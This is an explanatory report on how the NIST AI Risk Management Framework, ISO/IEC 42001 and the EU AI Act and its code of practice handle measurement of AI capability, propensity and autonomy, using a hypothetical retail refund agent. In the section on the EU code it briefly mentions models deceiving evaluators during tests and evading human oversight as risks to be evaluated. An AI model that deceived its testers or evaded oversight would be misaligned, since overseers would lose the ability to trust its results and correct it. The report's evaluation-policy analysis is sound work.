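# How well standards-based AI risk management frameworks measure capabilities and autonomy

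## What these frameworks are and what it means to measure an AI system

An AI risk management framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and treat the risks of its AI systems. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool or a shop adding a chatbot to its website can use one to decide who is responsible for the system, which harms to look for, how to test for them and what to do with the results. The best-known frameworks come from standards bodies or build on their texts.

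A retailer might hand its customer service to an AI agent, which is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it take actions toward a goal. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can pay refunds. Before launch, the retailer wants to know how often the agent will pay refunds it should not and how often it will reject valid claims. Measuring the system, in the frameworks' sense, means turning those concerns into observations that someone else could check.

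### Who writes the frameworks, and what force they have

The main framework in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and standards but does not regulate companies. It released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework divides risk management into four functions, GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. MEASURE covers testing, metrics and monitoring. NIST also writes supplements called profiles, each of which applies the framework to one kind of system. The generative AI profile, released in July 2024, covers twelve risk areas and suggests more than two hundred actions.

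Organisations cannot be certified against the NIST framework, and NIST does not penalise those that ignore it. But US agencies and procurement offices increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a practitioner's comparison of the American, international and European texts. Colorado's original AI Act also recognised the framework as a basis for a defence in court, but the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

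The international framework is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An annex lists thirty-eight controls under nine objectives. Adoption is voluntary, but a company can be certified under this framework. An accredited body audits the organisation, and the certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. If the retailer holds a certificate, its customers and suppliers know that it has a working procedure for assessing AI risk, but not how many wrong refunds the agent pays.

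The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It sorts systems into tiers, mostly by intended purpose, and reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management system and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, among other duties. According to Dhiman, EU negotiators agreed an amending package in May 2026 that postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

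Technical standards and a code of practice supplement the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, write the technical standards for the Act's high-risk duties at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching duty. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties and show in some other way that it complies.

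The retailer using the refund agent would probably have to do little more under the Act than tell customers they are dealing with a machine, because customer service is not on the high-risk list. The developer of the underlying model has had its own duties since August 2025. Dhiman criticises the tables, common in guidance for companies, that match the three main texts clause by clause as if work done for one counted for the others. He argues that they mislead because voluntary certification cannot replace conformity with the law, and because each text governs something different: the Act governs a system and the companies that supply or use it, ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation, and the NIST framework the handling of risk over a system's life. He also sees a widening gap between all three texts and general-purpose and agentic AI.

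### The change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

American documents from late 2026 use a different term for the same technology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order defines SI as whatever existing US law defines as AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the president's science adviser had sixty days to draft a definition for Congress.

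In the title of a NIST document, "superintelligence" means AI of any kind, including the retailer's refund agent, although in the technical literature it usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. For example, the "Agentic SI Systems" in the draft report on attacks and defences that NIST (2026) announced in November are AI agents.

The wording also doesn't reliably date a document. NASA's 2024 explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*, now has the new term in its title and a notice citing order 14434. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new heading but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". New drafts have numbers beginning "SP 2400", while earlier ones in the same line of work have numbers beginning "NIST AI 800". The framework's name is changing too. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI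 Risk Management Framework 2.0" for comment. It is the successor to version 1.0, and the graphic with the announcement shows the same four functions.

The NIST centre that evaluates advanced AI has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. By June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). After the order it became CAISSI, though NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists an assessment of a Chinese model from the summer of 2026 under the previous name. The centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It therefore tests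 models itself, which an organisation that writes a general framework need not do.

### Process standards and test standards

Whether the law requires a company to follow a text is separate from how precisely the text defines what following it involves. The text's precision probably matters more for measurement.

A process standard requires an organization to assess risks, choose and run tests, record the results and act on them. A test standard specifies the procedure, the conditions, the quantity to record and the value that counts as passing. The US safety standard for bicycle helmets is a test standard. A laboratory drops the helmet from a set height onto an anvil of a set shape, and the helmet fails if the dummy head inside decelerates at more than 300 times the acceleration of gravity. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model of helmet independently and compare their figures.

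ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, and the NIST framework is built the same way, though it is only guidance. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for objective, repeatable or scalable testing. On safety, an organisation should demonstrate that a system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". The organisation determines and documents that tolerance in an earlier step, so it sets its own pass mark. Suppose two retailers deploy the same refund agent and each handles 50,000 requests a year. One tolerates one wrong payment per 100 requests, or 500 a year, and the other tolerates one per 10,000, or five a year. If the agent makes 300 wrong payments a year at each, the first retailer has met its own criterion and the second has not, even though the software and its behaviour are identical.

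There is a decent case for not prescribing fixed tests in these frameworks. A wrong refund and a missed tumour cause very different harms, so no single test could serve both a retailer and a hospital. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly because AI systems change every few months. NIST says the actions in its framework are not a checklist and lets organisations choose among them according to their resources. This flexibility makes comparison difficult. When a company says it follows the NIST framework, it is describing how it works, and a customer or regulator can't infer an error rate from that.

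Some of the missing detail is beginning to appear in separate documents on methods. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a November 2026 draft from NIST's CAISSI, covers how to evaluate uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. An earlier NIST paper, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of evaluating language models. According to NIST's summary, it argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. These documents describe how to test a system but, unlike a helmet standard, do not set the number that separates a pass from a fail.

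### What a test of the refund agent would have to establish

Capability is what a system can do when its testers set it up to do its best. To measure it, the retailer's team gives the agent clear instructions and working access to orders and delivery records, then counts how many claims it settles correctly. Bringing out the system's best performance through prompting, tools and tuning is called elicitation, and it greatly affects the result. If the team forgets to connect the delivery records, the agent may fail every claim about a missing parcel, and the low score will be due more to the team's set-up than to the agent. Capabilities also include things nobody wants the agent to do, such as redirecting a refund to a different bank account, even if it has never done them.

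Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a coat 45 days after buying it, past the shop's 30-day limit, and threaten a bad review. The agent is capable of refusing, paying or passing the case to a human colleague. Its propensity to give way is the share of such conversations in which it pays. The team can't infer that share from a high score for settling ordinary claims, so it has to put the agent in this situation many times.

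Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. When an AI agent issues refunds for a retailer, a clerk might approve every refund, approve only those above $200, or approve none and read a summary at the end of the month. The same model, with the same test scores, could be used in all three arrangements. A clerk who approves every refund can reject a mistaken one in seconds, but if the clerk only reads the monthly summary, the retailer loses the money and the agent may repeat the mistake for weeks before anyone notices. Autonomy therefore depends on the permissions and supervision around a model as well as on the model, which is one reason that testing a model alone gives little information about its autonomy.

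The team might test the agent with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It could collect 100 written refund requests, record the right decision for each, and count how many the agent gets right. The agent might score 90 on Monday and 84 on the same requests on Tuesday, because a language model's output usually depends partly on chance. A result is repeatable if the same team can get it again, and reproducible if a different team can. Reproducibility is harder to achieve because the second team has to rebuild the test from a written description and will fill any gaps in its own way. It may word the instructions differently, or allow the agent more steps before counting a failure.

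A result can pass both checks and still mislead. Suppose that 95 of the 100 requests are valid claims. An agent that pays everybody will score 95 on every run, for every team, without stopping any of the five invalid claims. The score accurately measures how often the agent agrees with the recorded decisions. But if the retailer presents it as evidence that the agent resists fraud, the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is said to measure. NIST includes "construct validation" among the things an organisation should identify and document, but does not specify how to do it.

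The team can fix that fault by adding bad claims until they make up half the set. It then has to consider external validity, which is whether a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. Each customer in the benchmark sends one polite message, while real customers argue for twenty messages, attach doctored photographs and tell one another which story worked. An agent that wrongly pays 2% of the bad claims in the benchmark might pay far more of them in December, and repeated runs of the benchmark would not reveal this.

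A company that measures an AI system under any of these frameworks has to check separately whether the required measurements give consistent results and whether they measure the right thing. More runs and fuller instructions can make a score more consistent without making it relevant, and a realistic test can give a different result each time.

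## What the frameworks ask organisations to measure

The MEASURE function of NIST's framework consists of 22 short statements, which NIST calls subcategories. Each describes an outcome the organisation should achieve, such as having examined and documented the system's privacy risk. A company might satisfy that statement with either a two-page memo or six months of testing.

NIST sorts the statements into four categories. MEASURE 1 covers the choice of methods and metrics, MEASURE 2 the evaluation of the system, MEASURE 3 the tracking of risks over time, and MEASURE 4 feedback on whether the measurements are working. Thirteen of the 22 statements belong to MEASURE 2. None of the 22 specifies a test, a sample size or a score. The wording comes from version 1.0, because NIST has so far released the next version only as a draft.

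### From the MAP list to the tests

MEASURE starts from a list the organisation has drawn up itself. In the MAP function, the organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under MEASURE 1.1, it then chooses metrics for the risks on that list, beginning with the most significant. Eight more subcategories, including those on safety, security, privacy and fairness, also refer back to MAP.

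The tests therefore cover only the risks the organisation has listed. Suppose nobody at the retailer considers that a customer could persuade the refund agent to pay money into a stranger's bank account. The risk doesn't appear under MAP, so the retailer sets no metric for it under MEASURE 1.1 and runs no safety test for it under MEASURE 2.6, but has still followed the framework. NIST tries to limit this problem. MAP 5.1 points organisations to public incident reports and outside feedback, and MEASURE 3.1 calls for staff and methods to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". But 3.1 relies partly on how the system performs in use, so the retailer may discover the risk only after the agent has paid a stranger.

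Under the second half of MEASURE 1.1, the organisation must document the risks that it "will not – or cannot" measure. "Cannot" covers risks for which no method exists, but "will not" is much broader, and a team could use it for a test that was too expensive. Even then, a record is better than none, because a later reader can see that the team chose not to run the test.

NIST's MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". The "and/or" means a colleague from another team is enough. The organisation also consults users, outside specialists and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance for risk has less reason to consult them.

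Four subcategories come closest to describing an actual test:

- **2.1** has the organisation document its test sets, its metrics and the details of its tools. A second team would need at least this much to repeat the work.
- **2.3** has it measure performance "qualitatively or quantitatively" under conditions similar to those of deployment. For the refund agent, that would mean a working copy of the order system and customers who argue. NIST doesn't define "similar".
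- **2.5** has it demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalise. If every test conversation was in English, the retailer should write that down.
- **2.6** has it evaluate safety regularly, show that the remaining risk is within tolerance, and show that the system can "fail safely" when it meets something beyond its knowledge. An agent that passes a confusing claim to a clerk fails safely. One that guesses does not.

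Of these, MEASURE 2.6 is the closest to a pass-or-fail test. It takes its list of risks from MAP and its risk tolerance from MAP 1.5.

MEASURE 2.13 concerns the organisation's measurements rather than the AI system. The organisation evaluates whether its TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's umbrella term for checking an AI system) was effective. A retailer that took this seriously would probably notice that an agent paying every claim can score 95 out of 100 on a badly balanced set of test claims, but a less careful retailer could just record that its team had reviewed the metrics and found them suitable. A separate NIST document, AI 800-2, covers how to build a good benchmark, and MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring after launch.

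### Capability and autonomy in the 2023 text

The words "autonomy" and "autonomous" do not appear in the framework's tables of outcomes. Elsewhere in version 1.0, NIST defines AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy, but no subcategory involves finding out how autonomous a system is or testing whether it behaves differently when it has more freedom.

The tables do cover human oversight. Under MAP 3.5, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes. Under MAP 2.2, it documents how people will use and oversee the system's output, and under MANAGE 2.4, it makes sure that someone can switch the system off. A retailer could meet MAP 3.5 with a procedure that requires a clerk to approve every refund above $200, but it would have to check how the clerk works to find out whether they read the requests before approving them. NIST's introduction to MEASURE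 mentions metrics for "human-AI configurations", the ways people and systems divide the work, but none of the 22 subcategories covers them.

Capability gets a little more attention, also under MAP. Under the heading of MAP 3, the organisation should understand the system's capabilities, compared with appropriate benchmarks, along with its goals, costs and benefits. Under MAP 3.3, it should set the scope of the application partly according to what the system can do. Both concern whether the system is fit for its intended job, such as whether the agent can handle refunds well enough for the retailer to give it that work. No subcategory specifically covers what else the agent could do with access to the order system. MEASURE 2 is arranged by "trustworthy characteristics" such as safety, security, privacy and fairness, and general capability is not one of them.

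The framework came out two months after ChatGPT, and much of it suits a system with one job, such as a model that scores loan applications. A bank can list most of what a credit model might do wrong because the model only produces a score. A language model with access to a company's software has no comparable limit on what it can do, and the organisation has to define one under MAP.

### What the generative AI profile adds

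NIST's main attempt to deal with this was its 2024 supplement for generative AI, AI 600-1, which has the same main title as the framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It adds suggested actions to the framework's existing subcategories, including 16 of the 22 in MEASURE. The six without any include 2.1, on documenting the tests, and 2.4, on monitoring. MAP 3.5, on human oversight, has none either. NIST explains that the working group behind the supplement concentrated on four themes (governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure) and that it may add further subcategories later.

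For capability, the most important addition is a warning under MEASURE 2.5 to avoid "extrapolating GAI system performance or capabilities from narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). An appendix gives examples of such assessments, including video games, intelligence tests and professional licensing exams. A person who passes a bar exam can usually do much ordinary legal work because in people the skills go together, but a model may have seen thousands of exam answers during training and still fail to notice that a contract is missing a page. For the same reason, another action is to keep tests of human proficiency separate from tests of a model's capabilities.

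NIST writes in the appendix that the tests available in 2024 may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. It adds that laboratory results may not extrapolate to real conditions, and that this gap is probably wider for generative AI because its answers change with the wording of a prompt and people use it in so many ways. Even attempts to break a model's safeguards with prompts, a popular form of testing, may not assess reliability systematically. The appendix gives organisations less guidance on what to do instead. The matching action under MEASURE 2.3 is to evaluate claims about capabilities "using empirically validated methods", but it does not name any.

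Some of the other actions are more concrete. Under 1.1, organisations should record which risks they can't measure quantitatively and explain why. Under 1.3, they should verify that the people running structured feedback exercises did not help to develop the same model. Under 4.2, they should test the system in real-world scenarios and record when a human operator overrides it. The override rate could serve as a rough measure of autonomy. If clerks overrule the refund agent in 15% of cases, for example, the retailer has a good reason to keep clerks checking the agent's decisions.

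The most technical addition comes under 2.13. NIST suggests building "measurement error models" to demonstrate the construct validity of each metric. A small example shows what part of this involves. The retailer wants to know how often its agent gives way to customers who threaten a bad review, and it uses a second AI model to read the transcripts and flag the cases. People then check a sample. They find that the second model catches 90% of the cases in which the agent really gave way, but also flags 2% of the conversations in which it did not. If $p$ is the true rate, the rate the retailer observes is

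$$q = 0.90\,p + 0.02\,(1 - p).$$

Suppose the second model flags 6.4% of conversations. Solving for $p$ gives 5%, so the raw figure overstates the problem by more than a quarter. The correction accounts for scoring errors, but the team still needs people who know the business to judge whether a threatened bad review fairly represents all the ways customers apply pressure. NIST also recommends using domain expertise for concepts that are hard to define, such as hateful content.

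The profile also covers dangerous capabilities. Organisations should have policies for evaluating "risk-relevant capabilities" before and after deployment. Before they develop a highly capable model, they should have a plan to test it periodically for capabilities in offensive hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Autonomy still gets little attention. "Autonomous agents" appear in a list of security threats, but none of the profile's twelve risk areas concerns a system that acts on its own. NIST limited the profile to risks with an existing base of evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That limit was defensible in July 2024, but by late 2026 companies were routinely giving agents work that used to take a skilled person a day or more.

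### One agent, two compliant shops

Suppose two retailers buy the same refund agent and both follow the framework carefully. One sells electronics and worries about fraud, because a false claim for a laptop costs it $1,200. The other sells clothes and is more concerned about its reputation, because a customer who can't return a $40 shirt tends not to come back.

| Outcome | Electronics shop | Clothing shop |
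|---|---|---|
| Main risk under MAP | Paying false claims | Rejecting honest customers |
| 1.1 Metric | Share of false claims paid | Share of valid claims rejected, after a clerk has checked each rejection |
| 1.1 Not measured | Customer annoyance | Fraud, because the shop has few proven cases |
| 1.3 Assessor | Its own internal auditors | An outside consultancy |
| 2.1 Test set | 200 false claims written by security staff | 2,000 valid claims from a two-week trial |
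| 2.3 Conditions | A copy of the live order system | Real customers in one region |
| 2.5 Stated limits | English only, no photographs | No data from the Christmas rush |
| 2.6 Tolerance and result | At most 2%; result 1% | At most 1%; result 0.5% |
| 2.13 Check on the metric | Two auditors grade a sample separately and compare | Staff compare the results with complaints |

Both shops have now produced something for every outcome in the table, and both results are within tolerance. The 1% and 0.5% figures aren't comparable, so a third shop that wants to buy the agent can't conclude from them that it works better for clothes. Neither shop has tested whether a customer can redirect a refund to another account.

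The electronics shop's result is also uncertain. The agent paid two false claims out of 200, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the true rate could well be above the shop's limit of 2%. NIST says in its introduction to MEASURE that testing should come with measures of uncertainty, but no subcategory covers what to do when the limit falls inside the confidence interval, so the shop can treat the 1% as a pass.

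In the clothing shop's trial, the agent rejected 160 of the 2,000 valid claims, and clerks reversed 150 of those rejections. The 0.5% rate of wrong rejections therefore describes the agent and the clerks together. If the shop relies on that figure and removes the clerks to save money, the rate rises to 8% without any change to the software. On a careful reading, the framework would require the shop to repeat its tests because the conditions of deployment have changed, but MEASURE does not specifically call for a new measurement when an organisation removes a human check.

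### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

The international standards leave at least as much to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with measurement mainly in clause 9.1, which follows a template ISO also uses for its quality management and information security standards. The organisation determines what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure and when to analyse the results. It keeps documents as evidence and evaluates how well its AI management system performs.

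That last evaluation is of the management system. A company might track the share of its AI projects that had a risk assessment before launch, or the average time it takes to close a reported incident. These measures are useful to a manager, but both could improve while an agent got steadily worse at judging refunds.

Other parts of ISO/IEC 42001 deal more directly with the AI itself. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It designs its risk assessments so that repeating them can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". This requirement applies to the procedure for assessing risk, not to tests of the AI. The organisation also assesses the possible consequences of its systems for individuals and societies. A control in the annex covers verification and validation, but the organisation again defines the measures and the criteria for using them.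 It may leave out a control if it records a justification.

An auditor can therefore fault the clothing shop if it promised to test every quarter but tested only once. The auditor has much less basis for objecting to the 1% tolerance, provided the shop followed its own procedure to set it.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on AI risk management, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under this definition, harm to outsiders counts as a risk to the extent that avoiding it is one of the organisation's objectives. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 partly makes up for this limitation. The two ISO standards cover autonomy slightly better than NIST's tables do, because both have annexes that list the level of automation as a source of risk that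 an organisation may want to consider, but neither requires organisations to measure it.

### Appendix 3 of the EU code

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a safety and security chapter that covers only models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter therefore does not cover the retailers, but it may well cover the company that built the model inside their agent.

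Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For example, a test of whether a model can find security holes in software lacks internal validity if the answers were in the model's training data, since a high score might then reflect memory. It lacks external validity if the test programs are a few hundred lines long and real targets run to millions, and it lacks reproducibility if a second team gets a very different score. NIST's call for "objective, repeatable, or scalable" testing is looser, since the "or", read literally, would allow a test that is scalable but neither objective nor repeatable.

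These requirements were new. In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the EU was the only jurisdiction to mandate evaluations of general-purpose models and that no standards existed to promote the quality of such evaluations. They proposed four criteria, the three in Appendix 3 plus portability, which is not listed there. Much of the practical detail on how to meet such criteria is in guidance outside the code. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, collects practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology, and arranges them by the stages of an evaluation, from design to documentation.

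Appendix 3 also covers elicitation, which NIST's Core does not. Developers that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an advocacy group's page comparing eight developers, these methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. They must also match what potential misusers could do and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. That may involve more computing time per answer, better tools or extra training.

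The Institute found that the developers' reports used "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of five attempts. A model that solves a task 20% of the time on a single try will solve it at least once in five independent tries with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. The 20% figure is the relevant one for a customer who wants reliable refunds, while 67% is closer to the relevant figure for a developer worried about an attacker who can retry freely. A requirement to match the capabilities of misusers favours the higher number, whereas an organisation following MEASURE 2.3 could report either.

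The code is stricter than MEASURE 1.3 about who does the testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code as requiring developers to have qualified external evaluators assess the model, so colleagues from another department do not count. The evaluators get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer is exempt if the model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer could not find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The second exemption may apply quite often, because few organisations have both the expertise and the security clearances or procedures that such work can require.

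Unlike the NIST tables, the code also names autonomy. Another appendix lists the capabilities that developers should consider as sources of systemic risk, including operating autonomously, long-term planning, evading human oversight and using tools. Propensities have a separate list. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider what a model can do on its own, even if nobody would otherwise have thought of it.

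The developer still decides what level of risk is unacceptable. For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of model capabilities, explain at which tier it would consider the risk unacceptable, and allow a safety margin. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, drafted framework text based on the code that shows how such a commitment might be structured. The text provides for lighter and fuller evaluations at set trigger points, scientific standards for the tests, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and "appropriate safety margins". A company that adopted it would still have to decide how large those margins should be.

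The Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A European official can therefore ask why a developer chose its tiers, and refusing to answer has consequences, which gives the code some weight that the NIST framework lacks.

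### The European harmonised standards

A different part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to test such a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Unlike NIST, the Act therefore requires a threshold, but it does not specify its value. Article 15 also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

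The harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing are supposed to supply the detail. Their joint committee on AI has been working on standards for risk management, accuracy and robustness, data quality, cybersecurity and quality management, among others. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the work is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the drafting, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. That month, the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, became the first to go out for public enquiry. At the end of 2025, the Commission had listed none of the standards in the Official Journal, so no company could yet use one to gain a presumption of conformity.

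The delay in completing the standards was one reason the Commission gave for postponing the high-risk duties. The completed standards are unlikely to set a universal figure for accuracy, since the same document has to cover exam grading and border control. They may well set out how a provider should choose a metric and justify a threshold. For general-purpose models, the code of practice stands in for a harmonised standard until one exists.

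### The missing pass mark

A company can comply with any of these texts without establishing that its system is safe enough, as the two shops did. A reader of their files can tell that both took the matter seriously, but not whether the agent should be handling other people's money. NIST writes in version 1.0 that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". In the 2024 profile, it tells organisations to establish minimum thresholds before they approve a system, but leaves them to choose the values.

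Version 1.0 of NIST's voluntary framework sets one outer limit. It says that development and deployment should stop where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risks. The profile suggests having a plan for this. But NIST doesn't specify how to measure whether a developer has reached the limit, so a company that never tested for the relevant capability could truthfully report that it had seen no sign of it.

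The usual argument for leaving out numerical limits is that a framework for every industry has to describe outcomes and leave the figures to others. A measurement institute also has no special authority to decide how many wrongly rejected customers a shop should tolerate, or how many tumours a diagnostic system may miss. It can explain how to measure these errors, and a law, a sector regulator or a contract can set the limit. For example, a hospital could require in its purchasing terms that a system find at least 95% of tumours in a specified set of scans, and use the NIST framework for the rest of its risk management.

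Setting a pass mark before there is a good test is also risky. NIST, relying on studies of models from 2023 and early 2024, reported in its 2024 profile that language models gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine to someone planning a biological attack. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out substantial help. Models could have kept meeting a pass mark tied to the earlier tests after those tests had stopped being informative, and developers would have had a reason to train for the score.

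These replies work well for the refund agent but are less convincing for what a general-purpose model can do by itself. A model that can find and exploit security holes in banking software can do so whether a clothing shop or a law firm has bought access to it, and neither customer is in a position to test for that. The argument from variety, that the user should choose the test because the harm depends on the use, is therefore weaker here. Two developers whose models pose the same danger also have no obvious reason to measure it differently. A common test would at least be possible, even if agreeing on the threshold took years. The EU code goes part of the way by regulating the quality of the tests and making developers commit to tiers in advance. But each developer still sets its own tiers, so a model "below the unacceptable tier" at one company may be more dangerous than a model described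 the same way at another.

Supporters of a process standard could argue that organisations that follow it end up with safer systems, whatever the text does or doesn't specify. Someone could test this claim by comparing the failure rates of similar systems at companies that use the framework and companies that don't. NIST had not done so when it published version 1.0. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of the framework, leaves such evaluations to "future NIST activities", including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy. It encourages organisations to evaluate periodically whether the framework has helped them. It also lists nine benefits that they can expect, which include better processes, clearer documentation, a stronger risk culture and a greater capacity for testing, but not a lower rate of failures or harm.

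## Turning a stated risk into a test

Before a retailer can test the risk that "the agent may pay refunds it should not", somebody has to decide what the result is for, define a wrong refund, choose claims to put to the agent and a way to score its answers, and then explain why the score is evidence about that risk. NIST's framework covers most of this work briefly in MEASURE 1.1, where the organisation selects its metrics. Since 2025, NIST and an international network of public evaluation bodies have described the steps in more detail.

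NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future international standard on TEVV, distinguishes evaluation from testing. An evaluation is any clear, documented way of finding out how far a system meets a set of criteria, and may consist of interviews. A test is narrower. It measures a characteristic that someone has already made measurable, using a repeatable procedure. NIST also separates verification, which compares a system with its specification, from validation, which compares it with what the user needs. The developer of the refund agent could verify that it rejects claims made after 30 days, but probably lacks the knowledge of the shop and its customers needed to validate it.

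Making a characteristic measurable is called operationalising it, and a team can easily operationalise the wrong thing. NIST's example is an organisation that wants to assess the security of a system but tests only the model inside it. A retailer would make this mistake if it checked that its model refuses to reveal other customers' bank details but not who can log in to the order database.

NIST planned to develop the *Outline* into a full "zero draft" and submit it to the American committee that contributes to ISO/IEC. In August 2026, NIST still listed only the outline. Even the finished standard would not prescribe particular tests, because NIST considers the methods too unsettled to standardise.

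### Objectives and benchmarks in NIST AI 800-2

NIST's most direct guidance on the subject is AI 800-2, a 30 January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST took comments until the end of March and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting it.

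According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), an objective includes both the intended use of the measurement and the capability or other construct it should capture. A construct is what a test is supposed to measure, usually something nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability or resistance to fraud. The intended use affects the design as much as the construct does. For example, a shop choosing between two agents needs to test them on refund claims difficult enough to separate them, while a shop deciding whether to stop employing clerks to check refunds needs to know how bad the agent's worst mistakes are, even if they are rare.

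After setting the objective, the evaluator documents what each candidate benchmark measures and whether it measures the construct directly or serves as a proxy. If the task is settling refund claims, a multiple-choice exam on consumer law would be a proxy, while a set of the shop's own past claims would be much closer to a direct measure. Smith reports that, according to NIST, benchmarks work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and less well on tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. Such benchmarks will therefore usually leave out the human supervision on which an agent's autonomy partly depends.

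*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, supports the draft's structure but objects to its emphasis on capability. It recommends making reliability a separate objective and gives an example close to the retailer's problem. The researchers had tested agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and used a language model to check the full transcripts against rules such as charging the correct amount. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. A retailer whose stated objective was to measure "ability to handle customer service" could therefore choose a relevant benchmark, run it properly and still learn little about the errors that cost it money.

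### The refund agent under the International Network's guidance

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and covers some of the choices in more detail. The Network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, so suppose the retailer hires an outside firm to test its refund agent.

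The firm starts with the purpose of the test, which is to find out whether the retailer can let the agent approve refunds below $200 without a clerk. The decision concerns one agent in one shop, so the firm doesn't need to rank models, and a high score on a well-known leaderboard would not answer the retailer's question.

Next, the firm must define the construct it will measure. "Resistance to fraud" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether the agent had shown it. The Network asks for a precise operational definition, a stated scope and a list of what the test leaves out. The firm might choose to measure the share of false claims below $200 that the agent pays when the customer writes in English and the agent can see the order and delivery records. It would then state that the test excludes stolen accounts and doctored photographs, so the retailer would know that a good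 result doesn't show the agent can resist either.

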